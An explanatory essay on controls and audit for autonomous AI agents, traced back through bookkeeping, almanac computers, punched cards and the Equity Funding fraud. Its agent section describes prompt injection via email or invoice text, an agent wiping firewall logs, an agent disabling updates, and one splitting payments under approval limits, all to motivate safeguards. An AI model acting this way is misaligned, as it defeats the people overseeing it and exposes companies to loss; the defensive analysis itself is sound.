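# Oversight, audit and record-keeping for autonomous AI agents

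## What oversight of an automated agent consists of

Oversight of an automated agent consists of the arrangements people use to decide what the software may do by itself, find out what it did, stop it when it goes wrong and determine who is responsible for the result. Organisations originally devised most of these arrangements, which accountants call internal controls, for employees who handled money and records. Companies now give some of that work to AI agents, so the same controls have to work on software that differs from both a human clerk and a conventional program.

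### Agents, tool calls and transcripts

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves the reader to decide what to do next. An agent is usually built around a large language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot. The surrounding software gives the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model then writes a request, known as a tool call, for instance to open a file or send a payment. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. The loop runs until the model indicates that it has finished or something stops it.

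The transcript records one such run step by step: the inputs, the model's written reasoning where the software keeps it, the tool calls and their results. Paying an invoice might take four calls (open the invoice, look up the supplier's bank account, submit the payment, mark the invoice as paid), so a run of 200 invoices would make about 800 calls, more than most people will read line by line.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, distinguishes agents from earlier language-model systems by their ability to pursue loosely specified objectives, act autonomously and make long-term plans. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers is hard to describe as low-risk and non-sensitive, yet the agencies include payments and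 procurement among their examples of what can go wrong.

### Seven functions

The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a rulebook for federal managers, lists sixteen common categories of control, from physical locks to performance reviews. Overseeing an agent involves roughly seven functions. This grouping is for convenience, and real procedures often serve several functions at once.

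| Function | Question it answers | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Who allowed this action, and within what limits? | Whether the facts behind the permission were true |
| Separation of duties | Could one person or program make a payment and also hide it? | Whether two parties are acting together |
| Recording | What happened, when, and on whose instruction? | Whether it should have happened |
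| Reconciliation | Do two independent records of the same events agree? | Whether both records rest on the same false entry |
| Monitoring with the power to stop | Is something going wrong now, and can someone halt it? | Whether activity that looks normal is honest |
| Independent audit | Do the other controls work, in the judgement of an outsider? | Whether the items outside the sample were sound |
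| Assignment of responsibility | Who must put it right and bear the consequences? | What happened |

Separation of duties needs the most care when applied to agents. GAO asks managers to divide authorising, processing and recording, reviewing, and handling the assets, but acknowledges that two employees can still defeat this control by colluding. For agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend distinct roles, such as one agent that reads and another that acts. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a committee of five accounting, finance and audit associations, adds that whoever can change the AI's settings should not also approve its output, a separation that was never needed for clerks.

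Recording can fail because an agent with wide access can destroy the record. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to write to both places. The agencies therefore recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs.

### Two hundred invoices

Suppose a company tells an agent to pay 200 supplier invoices totalling £500,000. Three things go wrong. The agent reads an invoice for £4,800 as £48,000. A fraudster has replaced one supplier's bank details in the company's files. The bank's confirmation of one payment doesn't arrive, so the agent sends that payment again.

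The misread invoice is the easiest to catch because it changes the totals. A rule that sends every payment above £10,000 to a manager would hold it for review. But she could miss the error if she read only the agent's summary, which shows £48,000 owed to a familiar supplier, and not the invoice, which shows £4,800. According to COSO, a manager who approves a posting from the AI's output alone is relying on the AI as evidence, while an employee who redoes the match, for all items or a sample, is not.

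Reconciliation gives the company another chance to catch the overpayment. The purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy, shows the lower figure, and the payments come to £43,200 more than they should even without the duplicate. This check works only if someone other than the agent worked out the £500,000. An agent that adds up its own readings gets £543,200, pays that amount and reports that the figures agree. If the company has neither the £10,000 rule nor an independent reconciliation, the overpayment will probably go uncorrected until the supplier mentions it.

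None of these controls catches the changed bank details. The supplier is real, the amount is right and the invoice matches its purchase order, so a manager who approves the payment is approving a genuine debt. The bank statement then shows one payment of the expected size. Separation of duties is the control that matters here, and it has to operate before the agent starts. One person enters a change to a supplier's account, and another confirms it by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. Without that second check, the payment goes to the fraudster even if every other control is followed. Monitoring is a weaker defence. The company can hold the first payment to any new account, but this delays payments to honest suppliers who have changed banks.

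The log also won't alert anyone when an attacker acts through the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action is taken under the agent's trusted identity.

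Approving the list of invoices in advance does not prevent the double payment, because the list is correct and the fault arises during the run. A ceiling of £500,000 on the whole job would eventually block a payment, but quite possibly a legitimate one to a supplier at the end of the queue. Monitoring can catch the duplicate in time if it compares each new payment with the last few and can hold any that match. Reconciliation catches it later, when the bank statement shows 201 payments against 200 invoices.

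Recording, independent audit and assigned responsibility help after a payment has gone wrong, though they would not have stopped any of these payments. Without a transcript, the company can see from its bank statement that it overpaid, but it may not be able to tell whether the agent misread the invoice, the supplier sent a wrong one or somebody altered a file. An auditor who checks a random 20 of the 200 invoices has only about a 27 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three faulty ones. The auditor does more good by checking whether anyone really makes the telephone calls about new bank details, because if nobody does, another fraudster can exploit the same gap. COSO wants each AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the outcome. Without one, the company may not recover the £43,200, because nobody is responsible for pursuing it.

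### Preventing, detecting and correcting

GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which act before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which discover it afterwards. How useful detection is depends on how quickly correction follows, and the correction may repair the event itself or the process that led to it. In the invoice run, the £10,000 rule and the telephone call are preventive controls, and the reconciliation is a detective one. Asking for the money back corrects the event, while changing the payment software so that the bank rejects a repeated request corrects the process. Monitoring can be preventive or detective, depending on whether the alert comes before or after the money leaves.

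GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally cheaper and more effective against fraud and improper payments. The example supports this more strongly for the fraud than for the misreading, because the fraudster will return nothing, while an honest supplier will probably return the £43,200 or set it against later bills. Finding the misreading a week late therefore costs little.

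A single procedure can combine these kinds of oversight. COSO describes a reconciliation agent that posts an entry automatically only when its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy rule. All other entries go to a queue for a person to review. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the new postings to check whether accuracy has dropped.

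### Accountability, auditability and auditing

After a bad payment, a company with all these procedures may still be unable to show whether anyone followed them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can tell whether the system followed the rules and who or what must answer for any breach. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to determine this. Auditing is reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

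The distinction matters because a company can pay for auditing and get very little for it. Suppose the log lists every payment but has no field for approvals. An auditor cannot tell whether a manager approved the £48,000 beforehand, and a longer log with the same fields would not help. Nian and colleagues call such a question undecidable from the record. They divide auditability into five dimensions, ranging from whether an auditor can recover the agent's actions to whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

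The paper also addresses the objection that blocking bad actions matters more than reconstructing them. It argues that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. The invoice run supports this argument, since every payment rule would have allowed the payment to the fraudster. The paper's central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, follows partly from its definition of accountability, which already presupposes evidence. Whether auditability is enough in practice remains open. By its own account, the paper does not include a complete audit of any deployed system, and its formal treatment covers only rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement for prior approval.

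An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, written after the laboratory incidents of July 2026, suggests a simple test that any organisation could run. The organisation picks one consequential action that an agent took in the past week. Using only existing records, it tries to establish who the agent was, what it could do at that moment, why the system permitted the action, what material influenced it, and how to reconstruct the sequence of events. A written policy of minimal access does not prove what access the agent had when it acted.

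### How an agent differs from a fixed program

Companies automated payments long before they had agents. COSO had already issued guidance on robotic process automation, which uses rule-based bots to execute predefined tasks. The seven functions apply to those bots too, but they are harder to apply to an agent.

A reviewer can read a fixed program's steps in advance, so approving the program comes close to approving its later runs, but an agent works out its steps from the goal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. An invoice agent instructed to clear its list could in principle split £48,000 into five payments of £9,600, each below the manager's limit. The software that executes the agent's calls should therefore enforce the limits and apply them to the total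 paid to each supplier. Infosecurity Magazine likewise recommends a separate policy layer that makes and records each authorisation decision independently of the model's reasoning.

The agent also acts on text written by strangers. A conventional payment program reads an invoice as a set of fields, but a language model receives both the invoice and its own instructions as text, so it may treat a sentence in the invoice as an instruction. Security specialists call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. The agencies give the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Similarly, the fraudster in the invoice example may not need access to the supplier file if the agent can edit it and the invoice states new bank details.

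Some agents hand parts of their work to other agents. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, separate planning, retrieval and execution agents approve payments together. When one payment turns out to be wrong, the fragmented logs make it difficult to find which component or design choice caused the error. Dividing the work this way can also look like separation of duties without providing much of it, because three agents built on one model may well misread the same invoice in the same way. This is a reason to prefer the cross-checks between independent models that COSO suggests.

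Finally, an agent given the same prompt twice may act differently, the agencies note, because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text or changes in the systems it touches. An auditor can often reproduce a fixed program's error by giving it the same input again. The invoice agent may read £4,800 correctly the second time, so the record of the original run is the main evidence of what went wrong. A successful test last month is also weaker assurance than it would be for a fixed program, particularly if the vendor has since updated the model. COSO therefore tells organisations to treat the output as a claim that needs validation, and to ask beforehand whether the job needs generative AI. If the 200 invoices all arrive in one standard format, a fixed program would probably pay them more reliably.

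## Checking clerks and punched cards, before 1954

Long before computers, a merchant with a few thousand entries in his books needed a way to check them without redoing them all. The usual method was double-entry bookkeeping, which Luca Pacioli, an Italian friar and mathematician, described in a printed textbook in 1494.

### What a balanced ledger proves

In double entry, the bookkeeper enters every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and as a credit for the same amount in another. An account is a running record of one thing, such as the cash in the shop or the debt to a particular supplier, and the ledger is the book that holds all the accounts. In the simplest cases, a debit means the business owns more or owes less, and a credit means it owns less or owes more. The owner's investment, called capital, counts as something the business owes her.

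Suppose a woman opens a cloth shop with £1,000 of her own money. The bookkeeper debits cash and credits capital. The owner then buys £400 of cloth from a weaver named Harris, who agrees to be paid later, so the bookkeeper debits cloth and credits Harris. When she pays Harris £150, the bookkeeper debits Harris and credits cash. To test the ledger, the bookkeeper works out the trial balance, a two-column list of what remains on each account.

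| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £850 | |
| Cloth | £400 | |
| Capital | | £1,000 |
| Harris | | £250 |
| Total | £1,250 | £1,250 |

The columns agree because every transaction put equal amounts on both sides. If the bookkeeper had entered the payment as £150 in the cash account but £15 in Harris's, the credits would come to £1,385. He would know that there was a mistake of £135, but not where it was.

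Some errors leave the two columns equal:

- The bookkeeper omits a transaction altogether. Without the payment to Harris, both columns come to £1,400.
- He makes an entry in the wrong account. If he debits the £150 to another supplier, Harrison, the columns again agree at £1,400, but the ledger shows £400 still owing to Harris.
- Two errors offset each other. He adds up the cloth account £100 too high and, by coincidence, the capital account £100 too high as well.
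- Somebody invents a transaction and enters it consistently. A dishonest clerk records £90 of cloth from a supplier who does not exist, records a cash payment for it and pockets the £90. The ledger now shows £760 in cash and £490 of cloth, and the trial balance still comes to £1,250 on each side.

To find these errors, the owner mostly needs evidence from outside the ledger. If she counts the cash after the omission, she finds £850 where the ledger shows £1,000. She will discover the entry in Harrison's account when Harris next bills her. She can find the invented purchase by counting the cloth, since the shelves hold £90 less than the ledger shows. Counting the cash would not expose it, because the money is gone and the ledger records the payment.

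### Cashier, bookkeeper and approver

A clerk who both holds the cash and keeps the ledger can carry out the £90 theft alone. A merchant's office, or counting house, could make this harder by dividing the work among three people. Accountants call this internal check, and it is an early form of separation of duties. The cashier holds the money and pays it out only against a signed voucher. The bookkeeper writes up the ledger from the vouchers and never handles cash. A partner in the firm signs each voucher after comparing the supplier's bill with the warehouse's note of what arrived.

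If the cashier takes £90, the ledger still shows £850 but the cash box holds £760. If the bookkeeper invents a purchase, the money stays in the box until the partner signs, and the partner finds no delivery note. The two can still steal together if the cashier takes the cash and the bookkeeper enters a payment that has no voucher. The cash then agrees with the ledger, and the partner will discover the theft only by asking to see the voucher for each payment. The arrangement also depends on the partner reading what he signs, and a shop with one clerk cannot use it.

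Internal check does little to catch honest mistakes in arithmetic. The three people do different jobs, so a bill the weaver has added up wrongly can pass all of them unless one of them adds it up again.

### Two computers and a comparer

Nevil Maskelyne, Astronomer Royal from 1765, organised this kind of repetition on a large scale to produce the *Nautical Almanac*, an annual book of astronomical tables for sailors that he published from 1767. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes the almanac as one of the most important concerns of the Board of Longitude, the official body on which Maskelyne sat. A navigator measured the distance between the Moon and a star, looked up the Greenwich time at which the almanac predicted that distance, and worked out his longitude from the difference between that time and local time. In a talk printed in the Computer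 Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2007), the historian Mary Croarken describes how Maskelyne produced the tables. The tables cut the navigator's calculation from more than four hours to about thirty minutes, but one wrong digit could put his estimate of the ship's position out by as much as 60 miles.

The people who calculated the tables were known as computers, a word that came to mean a machine only in the late 1950s. Most were schoolmasters, clergymen or surveyors who worked at home for piece rates. A single figure could require up to twelve look-ups in other tables and fourteen arithmetical operations. Maskelyne sent each computer the necessary books and a set of written "computing rules", and insisted that everyone follow them. Daston, in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, adds that printed forms listed the steps in order, with the table to consult at each one.

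Two computers calculated each month's values and posted their results to Maskelyne, who passed both sets to a comparer. The comparer looked for discrepancies and wrote back with corrections. He also calculated some typical values himself to guard against systematic errors, such as both computers getting the same wrong answer from a misprinted table.

For the Moon's position, however, one computer calculated the values for noon each day and another those for midnight, so neither could copy the other's figures. The comparer merged the two lists and subtracted each value from the next, then did the same to the results, for six rounds in all. The method works because the Moon's position changes smoothly. In a simpler series, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, the differences are 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, and the differences between those are all 2. If somebody writes 17 in place of 16, the second row of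 differences becomes 2, 3, 0, 3, and the disturbance centres on the faulty figure. The comparer returned the merged list to the computers only after it passed this test. They then filled in the Moon's position for every three hours and calculated its distances from the stars.

In 1770 the comparer Malachy Hitchins found that two computers, Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins, had been copying from each other. According to Croarken, their tables were too similar to have been produced separately. Maskelyne dismissed them both and demanded that they pay for the extra work they had caused Hitchins. The two men lived in London, moved in the same social circle and went to the same coffee house. Maskelyne afterwards tried to assign each month's work to computers who lived far apart.

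Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a month's tables contain 1,000 figures and each computer gets ten of them wrong. If they work separately, the comparer will see about twenty disagreements. There is only about a one in ten chance that both went wrong on the same figure, and even then they would probably have written different wrong figures. If one copies the other, all ten errors appear in both sets and the comparison finds none of them. The forms look complete, but the office has paid for two calculations and received one. A comparer who took every agreement as a sign of accuracy would have passed the tables, but Hitchins could detect the copying because honest computers disagree now and then, which made an almost perfect match suspicious.

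Croarken attributes the almanac's reputation for accuracy only partly to duplication, noting that repeating a calculation and comparing the results is not the most efficient or effective way to find errors. She also credits the care with which Maskelyne trained the computers and had them check their own work first. Each year he also compared the almanac with its French counterpart, the *Connaissance des Temps*, and published corrections. The French list of corrections was usually longer, which is modest evidence that his almanac was more accurate, though the length of such a list also depends on how thoroughly the publisher looks for errors.

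Maskelyne's records of who did the work were good but not perfect. Croarken can name the computers for each month from 1767 to 1811, yet until 1784 the account books credited John Edwards of Ludlow with calculations his wife Mary had been doing. When John died, Maskelyne kept sending her the work and changed the name in the books. Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards, an 18th-century woman who worked for decades* says that after Hitchins died in 1809, she compared six months of tables while still computing six months for each almanac. Computing and comparing stayed separate only if she never compared the months she had computed.

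Other large calculations relied on similar methods. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a huge set of logarithm tables in 1791. He reduced most of the work to addition and subtraction and, as Daston recounts, had his seventy or eighty workers do it in duplicate. Mary Clem, who worked at Iowa State's statistical laboratory in the early twentieth century, developed what she called "zero checks", according to The Christian Science Monitor. These were sums that come to zero if the working is right, as debits minus credits do in a correct ledger.

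### Checking a batch of cards

By the late 1920s the almanac's office was using punched cards, on which the position of each hole stands for a digit. Leslie Comrie, who ran the office, wanted to use the Hollerith company's machines to calculate the Moon's positions. In Daston's account, staff had to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards for the job. Railways and insurers used similar machines for freight records and accounts.

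Cards changed where errors could enter and how easily anyone would notice them. A tabulator, the machine that reads and adds the cards, adds a wrong figure as readily as a right one. A Columbia University history of computing quotes Comrie's description of one that added all the cards for a date, stopped, printed the total, cleared its counters and carried on without any attention from the operator. No clerk looked at the individual figures along the way, so offices put their checks before and after the machine. A typical sequence for a batch of invoices ran as follows:

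1. The department that holds the invoices counts them and adds up the amounts. It also adds up the suppliers' account numbers. It writes the three results on a slip that travels with the batch.
2. An operator reads each invoice and punches its details onto a card.
3. A second operator puts the punched card into a machine called a verifier and types the details again from the same invoice. The verifier compares each keystroke with the holes. If everything matches, it cuts a notch in the edge of the card, and if not, someone has to find out which operator was wrong.
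4. The tabulator reads the whole batch and prints its own count and totals.
5. A clerk compares these with the slip and holds the batch until somebody has explained any difference.

The number of cards is the record count, and the sum of the amounts is the batch total. Accountants call the sum of the account numbers a hash total. It has no meaning of its own, since nobody needs to know what a list of account numbers adds up to, but it changes if somebody mistypes one of them. (The cryptographic hashes that protect modern logs are a different thing.) Here is a batch of five:

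| Card | Account number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1042 | £120 |
| 2 | 2317 | £85 |
| 3 | 1588 | £240 |
| 4 | 3096 | £60 |
| 5 | 2751 | £195 |
| Control figures | 10,794 | £700 |

Different faults show up in different checks:

| Fault | Record count | Batch total | Hash total | Second keying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card 4 goes missing after verification | Catches (4) | Catches (£640) | Catches (7,698) | Misses |
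| Operator punches £240 as £420 | Misses | Catches (£880) | Misses | Catches |
| Operator punches account 1588 as 1858 | Misses | Misses | Catches (11,064) | Catches |
| Operator swaps the account numbers on cards 2 and 3 | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |

With the swap, the company would credit £240 to supplier 2317, whom it owes £85, and £85 to supplier 1588, whom it owes £240. The batch total is still £700 because the amounts have not changed. The hash total is meant to protect the account numbers, but it does not reveal the mistake because the same five numbers add up to 10,794 in any order. The second keying does reveal it, because the operator reads the invoice for £85 and types 2317, but the card is punched with 1588. An office could also multiply each account number by its amount and add up the products. The swap would change that sum by 112,995.

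Even the second keying can't catch a mistake on the invoice itself. If the supplier's number is wrong on the paper, both operators will type the wrong number. Both may also read a smudged 7 as a 1. If a clerk slips a forged invoice into the pile before the department works out its totals, the control figures will all include it and will still agree. The partner with the delivery notes has to find the forgery. The control figures, like the expected total in the invoice agent's run, also have to come from someone other than the people whose work they check.

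### Work that a second person could repeat

Preparing work for the machines took a lot of thought. Daston relates that before the machines, Comrie could tell one experienced man to "do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished pages four or five months later. With the machines, the same job took six or seven people and perhaps 100 to 120 separate sets of instructions, and preparation made up 20 or 30 per cent of the whole calculation. Georges Bolle, who brought the machines into the accounts department of a French railway, advised managers to "first organize, then mechanize".

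These detailed instructions also made duplicate calculation and second keying possible. Both methods assume that the steps are fixed in advance and lead to one right answer, so if two workers with the same papers get different results, somebody has made a mistake. The assumption holds for a lunar table or an invoice, but not for much of the other work in a counting house. If the cloth merchant sends two buyers to find good wool at a fair price, they may well come back with different wool from different farms, and she will not be able to tell by comparing their purchases whether either chose badly or took a bribe.

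## Auditing the first computerised accounts, 1954–2002

Payroll was an obvious job for an early computer because the work is routine. In 1954 General Electric (GE) bought a UNIVAC I for its new appliance factory in Louisville, Kentucky, and became the machine's first commercial customer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business*. A GE programmer recalled that the company's accounting staff took on the first payroll system, for the department that made washers and dryers (Computer History Museum archive, 2016). The computer cost $1.2 million and came with no programming tools, according to Computerworld's *GE Appliance Park still an IT innovator*. GE underestimated how hard it would be to fit the machine into the business, and reports of its trouble made other buyers nervous.

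### What the paper used to show

In a payroll office without a computer, one clerk might add up the hours on each time card, another work out the wages, and a third write the cheques and post the amounts to an earnings ledger. An auditor could follow a week's wages from card to cheque through papers in several people's handwriting, see where somebody had altered a figure, and ask that person why. The clerks also noticed things that nobody had told them to look for. A clerk who knew that a man was in hospital would query his overtime, but a program would flag it only if a programmer had written a test for it.

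An IBM manual, *In Line Electronic Accounting Internal Control and Audit Trail*, gives the example of a customer's order. The computer deducts the goods from stock, works out the invoice, charges the customer's account and updates the sales figures, all in its own memory. The invoice may be the only record anyone can see. Such a system overwrites the permanent balances, so the previous ones are lost unless the designers arranged to keep them. Magnetic tape made earlier balances easier to audit, because each run usually wrote the new balances to a fresh reel and left the old reel intact.

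### Auditing around the computer

At first most auditors ignored what went on inside the computer. To check a payroll of 1,000 people, an auditor might pick 30 time cards, work out the wages by hand and compare the results with the printed payroll. Accountants call this auditing around the computer.

There was a reasonable argument for checking the paper records without examining the program. The company still kept the time cards and printed the payroll, so the auditor had both the input and the output on paper. A computer also applies the same instructions every time, so a mistake in the overtime rule would show up in almost any sample that included overtime. A less defensible reason was that few auditors could read a program.

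The argument fails if the program treats one person differently. If a programmer inserts an instruction that adds ten hours to the card of employee 7134, a friend of his, the auditor has only a 3 per cent chance of picking that card. The method also fails when there is no paper at one end, as when a bank's computer calculates interest and adds it to an account without anyone filling in a form.

### Auditing through the computer

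ISACA's *Computer Technology and Auditing* links the founding of an association for computer auditors to the spread of mainframes in the 1960s, when companies began to see that they needed controls over the machines. Auditors came to use four main techniques to audit through the computer, which means testing what the programs do with the data.

A test deck is a set of invented transactions, originally on punched cards, for which the auditor has worked out the right answers beforehand. One card might show 45 hours at $2 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, so the program should pay $95. Another might show 170 hours in a week, which the program should reject. Correct results prove only that one copy of the program handled these cases properly on that day. The company may have used a different copy for the rest of the year, and dishonest staff could give the auditor a clean one. The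 test also misses code that favours a single employee, such as number 7134, unless the auditor happens to use that number.

In parallel simulation, the auditor writes a separate payroll program, runs the real time cards through it and compares the results with the company's. For employee 7134, who worked 40 hours, the auditor's program might calculate $80 and the company's $110. This checks everyone on the payroll, but someone has to write and maintain the second program. If the auditor copies the company's misunderstanding of the overtime rule, both programs will produce the same wrong wages, much as Maskelyne's two human computers produced the same errors when they copied from each other.

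The auditor can also add a dummy employee to the live system and submit time cards for him throughout the year. Auditors call this an integrated test facility. It tests the program the company actually uses to pay people, which a test deck may not. But the dummy's wages enter the company's totals, so somebody has to remove them. A programmer who learns the dummy's employee number can also make sure the program always calculates the dummy's pay correctly.

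Finally, audit software reads the company's files directly. It can add up the figures in a file, pick a sample, or list employees who share an address. The results depend on the file, so the auditor has to check that it is the real one and is complete.

| Technique | Wrong overtime rule for everyone | Ten extra hours for employee 7134 | Invented employee with forged time cards |
|---|---|---|---|
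| Around the computer, 30 cards | Catches | Probably misses | Probably misses |
| Test deck | Catches, if a card has overtime | Misses | Misses |
| Parallel simulation | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Dummy employee | Catches, if he works overtime | Misses | Misses |
| Audit software | Catches, if it recalculates wages | Catches, if it compares hours paid with hours worked | Catches, if he shares an address with someone |

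Most of these tests don't detect the invented employee because the program correctly pays him for the hours on his cards. A surer way to find him is to go to the factory on payday and see who collects the cheques.

### Equity Funding's loans

Equity Funding Corporation of America, a financial company in Los Angeles, invented customers on a far larger scale. It sold mutual-fund shares and life insurance as a package. The *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), published by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, gives the example of a customer who buys $1,000 of shares, borrows $400 against them and uses the loan to pay the first year's insurance premium.

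Officers of the company falsified the loans first, apparently from 1964. Grosman, the partner at the accounting firm Touche Ross who ran the audit after the company collapsed, describes how little work this took in *How to audit a known fraud* (1976). Until at least 1969, one accounting entry each month or quarter increased both the amount that customers owed and the company's commission income. The entry did not involve a computer, and because it balanced, a trial balance would not have revealed it.

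The weak point was the list of individual loans, which should have added up to the ledger total. When Touche Ross arrived in April 1973, the ledger showed about $108 million of loans, but the detailed computer file totalled only $43 million. Grosman's team spent a lot of time establishing that the file was complete and that no other valid loans existed.

Earlier auditors had not seen this gap because the company gave them a false list. The AICPA committee found that, for the 1972 audit, staff used the computer to repeat the genuine loans until they reached the total they needed. The printout left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Three digits allow only 1,000 different numbers, so even an honest list of 50,000 loans would have repeated each number about fifty times. Robertson (1973) reports in *Those daring young con men of equity funding*,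 an investigation for Fortune magazine, that about 20,000 real customer plans became 50,000 in this way.

The auditors picked 2,000 of the plans and asked to write to the customers. According to Robertson, somebody at the company ran the sample back through the computer to find duplicates and gave the auditors other names and addresses for the duplicates, including those of friends who could send back the right answer.

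In an earlier, much cruder trick, the company added $2 million to the total at the bottom of one year's printout without adding any loans to the list, as a federal appeals court recounts in *United States of America v. Julian S. H. Weiner* (1978). An auditor could have found the discrepancy by totalling the listed loans on an adding machine.

### The invented policies

According to the AICPA committee, the company's life insurance subsidiary also began inventing policies in 1969. It sold them to reinsurers, other insurance companies that took over the risk in return for most of the later premiums. A reinsurer typically paid 180 per cent of the first year's premium, while the subsidiary kept the premium, so the subsidiary gained 80 per cent in cash, or $320 on an invented policy with a $400 premium.

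The next year, the subsidiary had to pay the reinsurer its share of each renewal premium, which Robertson puts at 90 per cent, or $360 in this example. There was no customer to collect it from, so the subsidiary had to invent and sell slightly more than one new policy to raise the money. The year after that, it owed money on both the old and new policies. If none of the policies lapsed, their number would more than double every year. An accountant who did a fuller calculation for Robertson found that a company starting with policies worth $1 million in premiums would have to invent over $3.7 billion of insurance in the tenth year alone.

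Later accounts often put the number of invented policies at more than 60,000. The AICPA committee found that about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of insurance on the subsidiary's books at the end of 1972 was fictitious.

Keeping up this many policies by hand would have taken an enormous amount of clerical work. In 1972 staff used the computer to rebuild the whole year's journals, policy files and ledger so that the fictitious business appeared to arrive steadily instead of all in one quarter. They invented deaths and cancellations at a plausible rate, and the company paid state taxes on premiums it had never received. According to Robertson, much of the false business was labelled in the computer as coming from "Department 99", supposedly a mail-order operation. The company never billed those customers, and some of the data-processing staff knew this and wondered why.

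### What the auditors accepted

When an auditor asked to see the file for an invented policy, staff at Equity Funding forged the application and the medical report, or produced papers from a genuine policy that had ended. The auditors also accepted evidence that came from the company itself. Haskins & Sells, which audited the insurance subsidiary until 1971, reasoned that the policyholders must exist because their premiums kept coming in from the parent company. But those premiums were mostly entries in accounts between the two companies.

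Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, another large firm, examined the policies for one of the reinsurers. In its second examination, more than 20 per cent of the sample had something wrong, such as a missing file. The obvious next step was to write to the policyholders, but Fred Levin, Equity Funding's second-in-command, always refused, saying it would upset the salesmen. The firm wrote to the salesmen instead, and 49 of 66 letters came back confirming the policies. Writing to policyholders was not standard practice at the time. The AICPA committee explains that insurers had little reason to exaggerate their policies, since each one is a promise to pay. Reinsurance had changed that incentive, but auditors had not yet changed their procedures to match.

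In 1972 the company also claimed to own $24 million of bonds held at a Chicago bank. The auditors planned to confirm this with the bank by letter, but the company gave them the address of an office it had rented under a name similar to the bank's. An officer flew to Chicago to intercept the letter and waited for days because the auditors had forgotten to post it. When it came, he apparently signed it and sent it back.

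A jury convicted three of the parent company's auditors of securities fraud, and the appeals court upheld the convictions. One had told junior auditors not to pursue areas that involved false information. Another had bought shares in Equity Funding while auditing it and later became its treasurer. Independent audit was the control that should have worked when the managers were dishonest, but these auditors were no longer independent.

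### Who exposed it

Ronald Secrist, an executive whom the company had fired in February 1973, exposed the fraud by telling the New York insurance department and Raymond Dirks, an insurance analyst, about it on 7 March. The SEC, the American securities regulator, had heard suggestions in 1971 that the company was overstating its assets, but dropped the matter after three former employees denied it. In *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr* (1973), the SEC's chairman told senators that the agency received its first significant information on 23 March, from a Wall Street Journal reporter. The SEC suspended trading in the shares from 28 March.

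Once people outside the company checked its records with the bank and policyholders, they found discrepancies within days. On 30 March Illinois insurance examiners went to the real bank in Chicago and found that it had never held the bonds. Auditors from Seidman & Seidman, who had taken over the account, telephoned supposed policyholders from some suspicious batches. Of the 35 they reached, only six confirmed that they had the policies on the company's books.

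Touche Ross later wrote to every policyholder, using its audit software to update the files and prepare the letters. The follow-up took two or three months. The fraudsters had marked the false policies with special codes so that the company could still run its genuine business. The replies showed that a list based on those codes was substantially accurate, but many people with real policies never answered, so a missing reply did not prove that a policy was false.

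### A computer fraud or an ordinary one

Newspapers called it a computer fraud, and some writers still do. *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, describes a "peculiar kind of computer crime" in which programs generated policies faster than any human forger could and hid them from the auditors. The AICPA committee preferred the term "computer-assisted fraud" because staff had made the main false entries by hand and used the computer to produce supporting records. Grosman calls it an ordinary securities fraud, meant to raise the share price.

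The committee and Grosman are the more reliable sources. Grosman audited the company, and the committee interviewed investigators and looked at some of the records. The committee had an interest in the answer because it was defending its own profession's standards, but its conclusion is still awkward for the auditors. It held that customary procedures, properly applied, gave a reasonable chance of detection without any special knowledge of computers.

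Both sides are partly right, because the company ran two schemes. The false loans could be faked by hand for years, but the company needed a computer to manage the false policies once there were tens of thousands of them, each with a premium, a renewal date and a plausible chance that the insured person would die. An auditor could have uncovered either scheme by telephoning enough customers, using contact details that the company had not supplied.

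### General and application controls

The committee recommended no new standards for computer records, but its list of customary procedures included having auditors control the production of the loan list, with full names and account numbers. The profession had just issued its first standard on the subject, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 3, in December 1974. It required auditors to consider the computer when evaluating a company's controls, and divided those controls into two kinds.

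Application controls, such as batch totals, are checks inside one process. A payroll program might reject a time card with more than 80 hours, or compare the number of cheques with the number of cards. General controls cover the whole computer operation: who may change a program, who tests the change, who may open the data files, and whether the programmers are kept apart from the people who run the machine.

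The 80-hour limit works only if nobody can quietly remove it. A programmer could delete it on Thursday, pay a friend for 120 hours and restore it on Friday. An auditor who tries a 120-hour card on Monday would see the program reject it and conclude that the control works. Only a general control, such as requiring a second person to install every change, prevents this. At Equity Funding, people from outside the data-processing department had access to the machines, programs and files.

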